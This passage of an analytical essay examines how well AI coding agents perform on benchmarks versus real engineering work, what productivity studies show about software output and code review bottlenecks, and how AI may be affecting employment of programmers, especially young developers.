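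Agents can be very useful without doing an engineer's whole job. The Rundown AI also reports a survey of 101 people on what share of their team they would hypothetically give up to have the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. People who gave that answer would presumably want the other 60% to direct the agents and deal with their failures.

People who have used the newest models sometimes rate them much higher. Latent Space, a publication for engineers who work with AI, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and tried it on every practical task its testers could think of. They called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers." The same model scored 65% in Epoch's test a few weeks later. Both assessments could be accurate, because Latent Space's testers chose their own tasks and knew what they wanted from each one, while Epoch's test also included work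 where much of the difficulty was working out what a good result would be.

### How far real work lags behind the tests

METR's curve allows a rough comparison between OpenAI's figures and METR's. If the two-to-four-hour tasks took a person 2.8 hours on average and the four-to-eight-hour tasks took 5.7 hours, fitting the curve to OpenAI's success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

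On this estimate, the horizon for OpenAI's real work grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, as it did on METR's tests, it would have grown almost fourfold. So agents were quickly getting better at real work, but the gap between real work and METR's tests seems to have widened. The change in what OpenAI's staff delegated could account for part of the difference.

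The writer Ramez Naam finds a much larger gap when he requires 80% reliability instead of 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that horizons based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on September 1, the tests imply a horizon of 26.7 hours, while his central estimate for OpenAI is about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

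He derives his METR figures from Epoch's index of benchmark scores, not from direct measurements. The comparison may also be unfair to the agents, because some tasks at a research company are impossible. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to make a new training method work when nobody could. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could never succeed more than 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero. Impossible tasks distort the 50% comparison less. A twelvefold gap is therefore a better guide than Naam's 33-fold or 133-fold gap, and it still leaves agents well short of their test results.

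### Where agents succeed and fail

OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Feedback probably explains much of the difference. When a training run goes wrong, the problem usually shows up in the metrics within minutes. Code that runs models for users has to fit into a large existing system, and a fault may stay hidden until millions of people use it at once.

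The dental company would see the same difference. An agent that watches the error log can check almost immediately whether restarting a program has helped. But if it changes how the program stores appointments, it may finish the task and report success long before anyone notices a mistake. The program might work until the clocks go back in autumn, when patients at a hundred clinics start arriving at the wrong time.

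GPT-6 Astra's botched experiment is a similar case. The program ran and produced numbers, so the agent got no warning that it had made a mistake. A person with some experience would have wondered why so many answers were missing.

Agents also struggle when nobody has written down what counts as good work. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many of its own graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The model crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models Epoch used could also suggest promising research directions, but had more trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run.

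A second AI that checks the first one's work may not solve this. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. If they can't recognize the better result, asking them to review and revise may only make them more confident in the worse one. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI leaves nearly all of its code review to agents, but it had spent months writing down its standards and turning them into automatic checks. Agents at a company that hasn't done this have much less to check the code against.

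### Whether agents are catching up

Agents are improving even at work that is hard to grade. The score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, its best score rose 17 points in less than a month. Epoch has also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try and staff now partly automate it. Removing tasks that AI has mastered from a test will make its progress look slower than it is.

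The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Claude supplied some of the ratings itself. The figure is therefore better evidence of how much work Anthropic delegates to Claude than of how well Claude does it alone.

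These gains support Amodei's claim that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. They don't show that the skills carry over fully, since OpenAI's agents still seem to do much worse on real work than on tests. If agents' horizon on real work stayed one-twelfth as long as on METR's tests, and both horizons doubled every 3.6 to 5 months, agents would reach any given horizon on real work about 13 to 18 months later than on the tests. That would only delay what Amodei forecasts. A slowdown on the parts of the job that give little feedback would be a more serious problem for his forecast, but there are still too few measurements of those parts to tell whether one is happening.

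Agents' need for supervision may also fall more slowly than their success rate rises. In September, Fortune reported that a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful jobs that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. An agent that needs one small correction in an afternoon is a great help to an engineer, but she can't yet leave it to work alone all day.

Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't settle whether AI can do an engineer's whole job. The Remote Labor Index uses separate projects whose assignments are already written out, and Epoch's tasks come from one small research group. A convincing trial would put AI agents in engineers' jobs for six months or more, at several companies with old software that customers use every day. The agents would get the same vague requests as engineers and could question the same customers. They would have to choose what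 to work on, release it and deal with the complaints.

People who didn't know which work came from agents would judge the results, and the companies would keep counting faults for months after the trial. AI could do the whole job if its work was judged as good as the engineers', had no more faults, and needed no more supervision. But agents don't have to pass this trial to threaten jobs. If one engineer could supervise agents that did the work of ten engineers, the agents would fail the trial, but a company that didn't need more software could still dismiss the other nine.

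## Does faster coding produce more software?

An agent that can't do an engineer's whole job may still make her much faster at parts of it. But a company can write code faster without giving its customers more software. Researchers have measured both coding speed and software output, and the gains in output are much smaller.

### Timing developers with and without AI

The best-known experiment on coding speed is now mostly of historical interest. From February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly selected which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach.

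Nate Rush and Joel Becker, who worked on the trial, avoided sweeping conclusions. Fortune reports that the sample was small and specialized and that the tools were new to the participants. Models have also improved a great deal since. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed has held up best, and it is a reason to be careful with surveys like the one in which Anthropic's researchers said they produced four times as much with AI.

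METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so neither result shows by itself that AI saved time.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and more developers than before refused to join. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

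Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her four hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves her 25% of her time overall. If she withholds from METR's trial three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, METR will measure a saving of only 14%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. METR could assign each developer to work either with or without AI on all their tasks, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks, but then even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part.

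METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models "cause material acceleration," though the fuller account calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how large the speedup is. Developers' refusals to work without AI suggest that they find it valuable. But developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them, so we can't infer from these refusals how much time it saves.

### From lines of code to releases

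A timed trial ends when the developer finishes her task. Demirer and colleagues instead tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, from lines of code to releases. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools.

In a matched event study, the researchers paired each developer who started using a tool with a similar one who didn't, then compared how their output changed. People often try new tools when they are busy, so the researchers chose partners who were also active on the matching date. They took the partner's figures from exactly one year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately.

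The table gives the increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
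| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

With all three generations of tools, developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The increases of 741% in lines and 20% in releases cover only agents that work alongside the developer. Demirer and colleagues couldn't isolate what agents working alone added to releases, so the 30% includes no separate contribution from those agents.

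The researchers checked whether developers become more active whenever they adopt a new tool. People who bought GitHub Pro, a subscription with no AI features, made more commits for a few weeks and then returned to normal. People who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, were still making 23% more commits after the initial burst, although Docker may itself make developers more productive. The 109% gain from agents working alongside the developer is far larger than either increase.

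The 180% is an average of individual developers' percentage increases, not the increase in total commits on GitHub. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. With agents working alongside them, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, while the most active quarter made 62% more.

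The pooled figure for releases also combines quite different results for different tools. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but hardly at all among users of Codex or the GitHub agent that works alongside the developer. Most developers had made no releases in the weeks before adoption, so the researchers had to exclude them from this part of the study.

AI tends to write long-winded code, which could explain part of the steep drop from lines to commits, but not the drop from commits to releases. Developers also weren't just splitting their work into smaller commits, since the average commit didn't get shorter. A more serious problem is that a release has no fixed size. If the dental software company publishes a new version every month, agents could triple the number of features in each version without changing the number of releases. Release counts may therefore understate how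 much more software customers get.

### New apps with few users

App stores give another measure of output, one that includes customers. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New browser extensions on the Chrome Web Store rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but it recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no such increase.

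But people didn't use new apps more in total. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores received in their first three months, and the totals stayed flat or fell. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be worse than earlier ones, or they may be as good but harder to find, since people have limited time to try new apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Some of the apps may also need more than three months to find an audience.

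They also argue that the extra apps aren't serving small groups of users especially well, because apps that did would get at least a modest number of downloads. That seems right for games or calendars. But a program that one clinic made to print its own insurance forms could be very useful with a single download, and the clinic would probably never put it in an app store.

### What happened inside companies

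Most professional programmers work on private code, which the GitHub study mostly misses. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 companies that track their engineers' work through the analytics firm Jellyfish. The data run from January 2021 to March 2026 and cover about 300 million events, including code changes, meetings and progress on assigned work.

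The companies adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and trials took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared changes at companies that had just adopted AI with changes at companies that had not yet done so or never did. This works if the two groups would otherwise have developed in similar ways. They think that is plausible because the time a company takes to approve a tool probably has little to do with the company's growth rate.

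Early AI assistants raised commits by 9% but had no statistically clear effect on lines of code or pull requests. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are far smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton count everyone at a company that has adopted agents, including engineers who rarely use them.

To measure finished work, the researchers counted issues that engineers had completed and put into use, as well as whole features or projects. Both counts rose slightly after companies adopted agents, but the increases could have been due to chance. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, so finished work grew at most about half as much as pull requests. The researchers also predicted how long each finished issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average, which suggests that the issues had not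 become bigger.

Slower code review seems to have offset much of the gain. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Similarly, Dubach cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and standard measures of delivery stayed the same. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that CircleCI, which runs automated checks for software teams, recorded a lot of activity on separate branches but flat or falling activity on the main version of the code.

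Review may not be the only reason. Jellyfish suggests that many companies still use agents for maintenance or old bugs rather than important features. Engineers may also spend the time they save on better tests, which benefit customers without adding features. Both explanations are compatible with a review bottleneck, and Chen and Stratton's data on longer reviews are direct evidence of one.

They found no detectable fall in employment either. Their estimates for agents rule out a decline of more than 2.9% in companies' total employment and more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. If agents had eliminated ten engineering jobs at a typical company with 100 engineers, the loss would have been indistinguishable from no effect in this study.

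In these companies, neither finished work nor the number of engineers changed detectably. The jobs may have survived because agents hadn't yet helped engineers finish much more work, which is what matters to an employer. There may have been little extra output for customers to buy, so the result also doesn't prove that cheaper software creates enough demand to save engineers' jobs.

### Why so much extra code adds so little

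Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for a shortage of people to review and release it, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. They estimate it at 0.25, which means code is a very poor substitute for the human work that follows it.

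Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort that goes into turning it into finished software, both starting at 1. If the two inputs have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.25, output is

*Y* = (0.5 × *C*^(−3) + 0.5 × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity *σ* through the formula (*σ* − 1)/*σ*. Doubling the code while human effort stays fixed multiplies output by (0.5/8 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and the multiplier is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so output can't rise by more than 26% however much code the agents write.

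The equal weights are only an illustration, but they make it easy to see how much depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Extra output from twice the code | Extra output from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | no limit |

The elasticity makes a modest difference when the amount of code doubles, but an enormous one as agents approach unlimited code. A small error in the estimate therefore matters more as AI improves. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula lets extra code partly make up for scarce review.

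The researchers' own best fit gives code a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Unlimited code would then raise output at the next step by 59%. But their model has five steps between lines of code and a release, and the gain shrinks at each one. After all five, code has a weight of 0.75^5, or about 0.24, and unlimited code raises releases by only 9%. That is close to the 10% they measured for autocomplete. If the model is right, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the increase in releases that faster code writing alone could produce.

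Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, about twice the 9% ceiling. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents helping with later steps too. The 9%, like the 26% in the simpler example, is a limit on what faster coding can achieve while people do everything else as before, so it should not be treated as a permanent limit on AI.

The estimate of 0.25 is also rough. Demirer and colleagues, who call their model "highly stylized," fitted it to autocomplete alone and assumed the same elasticity at every step. They also held human effort fixed at each step. But an engineer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, so companies should be able to do somewhat better than the formula predicts.

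### Whether AI can take over review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The firm set no limit on their spending on AI tools. AI took on much of the reviewing, and pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

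The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, so engineers probably weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the firm's target for pull requests. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI was associated with a gain of about 1.46 times, less than the full doubling. They can't be sure of the exact size because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

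Human reviewers couldn't read everything. The firm's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less thorough, with the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer falling from about 39% to 21%.

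The firm didn't start undoing more of its changes, and it still merged most of what its developers proposed. This is the best evidence here that a company can ease the review bottleneck with AI, but it's limited. Engineers can only undo a change once they notice a problem, and defects in AI-written code may not appear until later. The study also had no measure of what the extra code was worth to customers.

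Most companies probably can't expect the same result yet. The researchers describe the firm as close to an ideal case and its gains as an upper bound. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The dental company, with years of old code, would have more trouble achieving such gains than a startup. The tools were also expensive, with spending on Claude Code rising from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

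*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests in public projects merge faster than people's and are less likely to get a review, though the gap in reviews is narrowing. This is consistent with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews take longer, because they studied companies. Volunteers may give agents simpler changes or accept code that a company would examine more closely.

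Demirer expects AI to take over more of the later steps. He told MIT Sloan that some of the remaining bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do because AI isn't yet good at them. Better models could remove those bottlenecks without learning what customers want.

### What newer data could change

These studies mostly describe models that are now old. The adopters in the GitHub study started using agents in 2025, and the company data end in March or April 2026, before Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra came out. At the pace METR measured, AI's time horizon more than quadruples in eight months.

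How much this matters depends on why developers' gains grew over time. Demirer and colleagues found that among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain in commits rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 became available in November 2025, while early autocomplete users, whose model didn't change, saw no such rise. This suggests that better models were responsible, and newer ones may already have raised output further. A study by He and colleagues found instead that developers gained more as they used AI more, with no clear extra gain after a new model came out. But the study couldn't identify which model each developer was using, and by then few developers at the firm worked without AI. The GitHub evidence from Demirer and colleagues is therefore somewhat stronger, though it concerns commits, and the bottleneck is at a later stage of producing software.

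The studies also miss a lot of software. Demirer and colleagues checked their method against GitHub's private records for November 2025 and found that it identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent. Chen and Stratton cover private code, but only at companies that track their engineering teams through Jellyfish. Neither study would count a tool that a receptionist builds for her clinic using an agent.

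People and organizations may be building more software for their own use. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. That figure doesn't show how much money this saved or whether the replacements worked well. Purchased software gained a larger share of US investment over the period the paper studied, so customers hadn't stopped buying on any large scale. But software that people build for themselves could add to total output without appearing in an app store or in any vendor's sales.

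Repeating Chen and Stratton's study with data from the second half of 2026 would give the clearest sign of whether the bottleneck is easing. If it is, completed issues and features would rise about as fast as pull requests, instead of at most half as fast. Reviews would also get shorter without customers reporting more faults over the following months. Shorter reviews alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because a company can shorten reviews by checking less.

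On GitHub, the gain in releases would move closer to the gain in commits, which is now about six times as large. Researchers would also have to check what each release contains, in case developers were just publishing smaller updates more often. If companies finished many more features but people still didn't use more software, customer demand would have replaced review as the limit. Better AI reviewers wouldn't increase demand, and these companies would have little reason to keep as many engineers.

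## Are programming jobs disappearing?

By Bessen's count, the United States had a record number of software developers in February 2026. Payroll records show that far fewer people in their early twenties work as developers than when ChatGPT came out. Both findings can be right because the first covers developers of all ages and the second covers only young ones. If 100 of a country's 1,000 developers were under 26, the total could grow even as the number under 26 fell sharply.

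| | 2022 | 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 1,000 | 1,040 | 4% more |
| Developers if earlier growth had continued | 1,000 | 1,216 | actual number is 14% lower |
| Developers under 26 | 100 | 80 | 20% fewer |

A journalist there could accurately report that the number of programming jobs is at a record high, that it is far below the trend, or that work for beginners has collapsed. None of these facts alone would show whether AI was responsible.

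Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, reports that developers made up a larger share of the United States population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly to $148,000. This is good evidence against mass unemployment among developers up to 2025, but an average can hide a bad market for beginners. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*, reports that advertised jobs for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years, while pay for senior developers rose sharply.

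### Half a million missing jobs

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) compare the number of programming jobs with the number there would have been without a slowdown. They use a monthly survey of US households to track "coders," meaning people in occupations where programming is an important skill. Coders make up about 3.7% of US workers. The group is much wider than software engineering, and includes some physicists and mathematicians as well as software developers, computer programmers and web developers.

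Before ChatGPT, the number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year. Since then it has grown by about 1% a year. But many of the industries that employ coders have also had a bad few years, which might have nothing to do with AI. Crane and Soto therefore estimate how fast the number of coders would have grown if it had kept pace with the rest of the workforce in the same industries. This expected growth is

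*s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + …,

where each *s* is the share of coders who work in an industry and each *g* is the growth of that industry's other jobs. Suppose 60% of coders work for software companies and 40% work for banks. If other jobs grow by 1% at software companies and by 4% at banks, the number of coders should grow by 2.2% (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4). If it doesn't grow at all, something has reduced demand for coders in particular.

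Before ChatGPT, coders' employment growth was already about 1 percentage point a year lower than that of other workers in their industries. Afterward, the gap widened to about 4 points. Crane and Soto ran the same test on the jobs least exposed to AI and found no consistent slowdown.

The result depends partly on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

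To show how much 3 points a year adds up to, they start with the 5.8 million coders of November 2022 and take off 3% a year for three years:

5.8 million × 0.97³ ≈ 5.3 million.

The difference is about 500,000 jobs that employers would otherwise have created, not jobs that people lost. If the dental company would have hired four more engineers but uses agents instead, the total rises by four even though nobody loses a job. Most of the people who would have filled the missing jobs probably work in other occupations, where some may still write code. Crane and Soto leave out any jobs that AI creates by making the whole economy more productive, and they warn against treating the 3 points as a simple measure of AI's effect.

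They also applied their method to bank tellers. The number of tellers in the US stayed roughly level from about 1980, although cash machines took over much of their work. Banking grew so much in that time that there would have been far more tellers if they had kept their share of bank jobs. Cash machines may therefore have greatly reduced banks' need for tellers without reducing the number of tellers, and AI could be doing the same to programmers.

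Companies may have slowed their hiring before AI did much of the work. Hiring and dismissing people is expensive, so a manager who expects agents to replace some engineers next year may leave a position empty now. That could explain why growth slowed even though Chen and Stratton found that companies with agents weren't finishing detectably more work.

### Why young people are missing out

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up.

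Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89/110 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. People aged 22 to 25 hold fewer than a tenth of the jobs, so total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

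The shortfall came from companies hiring fewer young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in exposed occupations as in others. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI's effects on the whole US labour market may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

The 19% covers many occupations, including customer service, and it hardly changes if the researchers leave out computer jobs. The October 2026 version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, which uses the same payroll records, shows a large decline in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for older ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the fall for the youngest group at nearly 20%, although accounts differ on whether to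 count it from 2024 or from late 2022.

AI may affect beginners most because of the kind of knowledge they have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish between codified knowledge, which people can learn from courses and manuals, and tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. A new graduate at the dental company can write a database query, and so can an agent. An engineer who has worked there for five years also knows which clinics will complain if the calendar changes. In the payroll data, jobs for young people grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and jobs for experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge.

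The first pattern is weak evidence because it is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for education. How people use Anthropic's Claude is a better clue. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand Claude whole tasks, but it didn't fall in the same way where they mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

A shortage of entry-level programming jobs doesn't have to raise unemployment much, since a computer science graduate who takes a job in sales still counts as employed. This may help explain why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers or other groups of workers. They studied graduates of all subjects, so a bad year for programmers alone would barely affect their results.

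### Other possible causes

Several other things happened around the time ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen themselves write in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the steep fall in jobs for young developers "is a consequence of various factors."

**Pandemic over-hiring.** Industries that employ many coders hired quickly when people spent more time online. Crane and Soto found that employment in these industries grew by 4.7% a year from early 2020 to October 2022 and has since shrunk by about 1% a year. It is now almost exactly what they would expect from its growth before the pandemic. Over-hiring is a good explanation for the overall slump in these industries, but it explains less well why coding jobs fell behind other jobs in the same industries, unless companies had over-hired coders in particular. Crane and Soto can't rule that out, because they assume that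 an industry keeps the same mix of jobs as it grows and shrinks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of young workers in all exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs at the start of the pandemic, then fell by about 30. That left their relative employment about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level, and over-hiring during the boom probably doesn't explain those 17 points.

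The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and the increases made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. But the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than jobs in industries such as construction. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed young workers at about 18 points. The adjustment relies on pre-2020 data that mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on software companies.

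From 2022, US companies had to spread the tax deduction for software development over several years instead of taking it all at once, which made developers more expensive to employ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that young workers fell behind even outside technology companies and computer jobs, so the tax change can't explain the whole pattern. It could still explain part of the fall among programmers, whom it affected most. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown for coders in industries that employ relatively few of them, where the tax change probably mattered less. They cite one study in which the change reduced research spending and another in which companies didn't cut their internal research.

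**Education.** The 18-point gap shrinks to 9 points when the researchers adjust for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and 9 is the better estimate. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. In occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in jobs both more and less exposed to AI, with only a small difference between them. Some of the decline in young developers' employment therefore seems to be part of a wider decline among young graduates.

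Beginners may learn more slowly when their colleagues work from home, which would make them less attractive to hire. Fortune reports that a New York Fed study attributes much of the rise in youth unemployment to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap of about 15 points after adjusting for remote work, but other researchers, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it could account for the fall in junior hiring.

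The timing suggests that AI explains the later part of the decline better than the beginning, because AI could do little of a programmer's job in late 2022. In their February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for overall hiring at each company and found that young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell significantly behind only from 2024, when the tools were better and more people used them. However, they say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that estimates of this kind have since become more sensitive to the method used.

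Their payroll sample also shows far worse results for young people than a large Census Bureau survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data and only 2 in the survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration, so it matters less for programmers. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey.

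Another way to look for AI's effect is to compare companies that use it with companies that don't. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a US study in which junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI, relative to those that didn't, while senior employment barely changed. Researchers in Denmark found the same pattern by age, but it was no stronger at companies that encouraged their staff to use AI. The Danish result counts against the view that AI is replacing beginners, although employees may use AI without encouragement and companies may stop hiring before they adopt it.

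AI has probably caused some of the decline in beginner jobs since 2024 and much less of the decline before that, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Economists at the Federal Reserve also see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few occupations, and think most of the change is still to come (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Even Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, doesn't see a "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market," according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

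### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Some companies, including Snap, say that people are already losing their jobs because of AI. But investors may prefer that explanation to overhiring or weak sales. Narayanan and Kapoor's findings on such layoffs are also a reason to doubt the companies' explanation.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research is also sceptical. Its *What is really happening to jobs* accepts that AI may be behind some narrow layoffs, but attributes others to pandemic over-hiring or to companies wanting cash to invest in AI. When companies cut jobs to fund AI, it is a reason for the layoffs even though it isn't doing the work of anyone who left. For example, a company that dismisses 50 engineers to pay for a data center may get less engineering done.

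SIEPR also cites press reports in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accuses companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI a "silver bullet excuse." They may be right, but both have money in AI and would rather people didn't blame it for unemployment.

Testing a claim like this would require following the work after the layoffs. If the dental company dismissed ten of its 40 engineers and the other 30 used agents to release just as many features with no more faults, AI would be a plausible explanation for the layoffs. It would be much less plausible if the company also abandoned two products or hired ten contractors six months later.

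Layoffs can't explain most of the shortfall among young workers, because young workers have been leaving and losing their jobs less often than before. College graduates in exposed jobs may be an exception, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study that found some evidence of more layoffs among them. But human resources executives told researchers that they see AI's effects mostly in combined roles and decisions not to hire, according to SIEPR. In Census Bureau data, only 5% of companies report that AI has changed how many people they employ, and as many of them report gains as losses.

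### How to recognize a lasting decline

If the slump comes from over-hiring, interest rates or managers waiting to see what agents can do, hiring should eventually recover. Companies that over-hired will lose their extra staff as people leave. Managers who stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work will have to resume hiring if it doesn't. The shortfall among young workers in jobs exposed to AI was still growing in June 2026, after interest rates had started to fall, so a temporary cause is less likely than it was a year earlier.

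Crane and Soto's comparison could help to show whether, for coders of all ages, companies are making a single adjustment to AI or starting a lasting decline. After a single adjustment, coders' share of each industry's jobs would level off at a lower point, and coding jobs would then grow as fast as other jobs. If the decline is lasting, that share would keep shrinking. The difference should become clearer over several more years, though each improvement in AI could start another round of adjustment.

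Employment by age will become harder to interpret. People who didn't get programming jobs at 23 in 2024 will be missing from the group aged 26 to 30 starting in 2027, even if companies treat experienced engineers as before. This might partly explain the modest declines among developers just above the youngest group. To find out whether AI has started to replace more experienced people, researchers will need to check how often companies hire and dismiss people of each age, as well as how many they employ.

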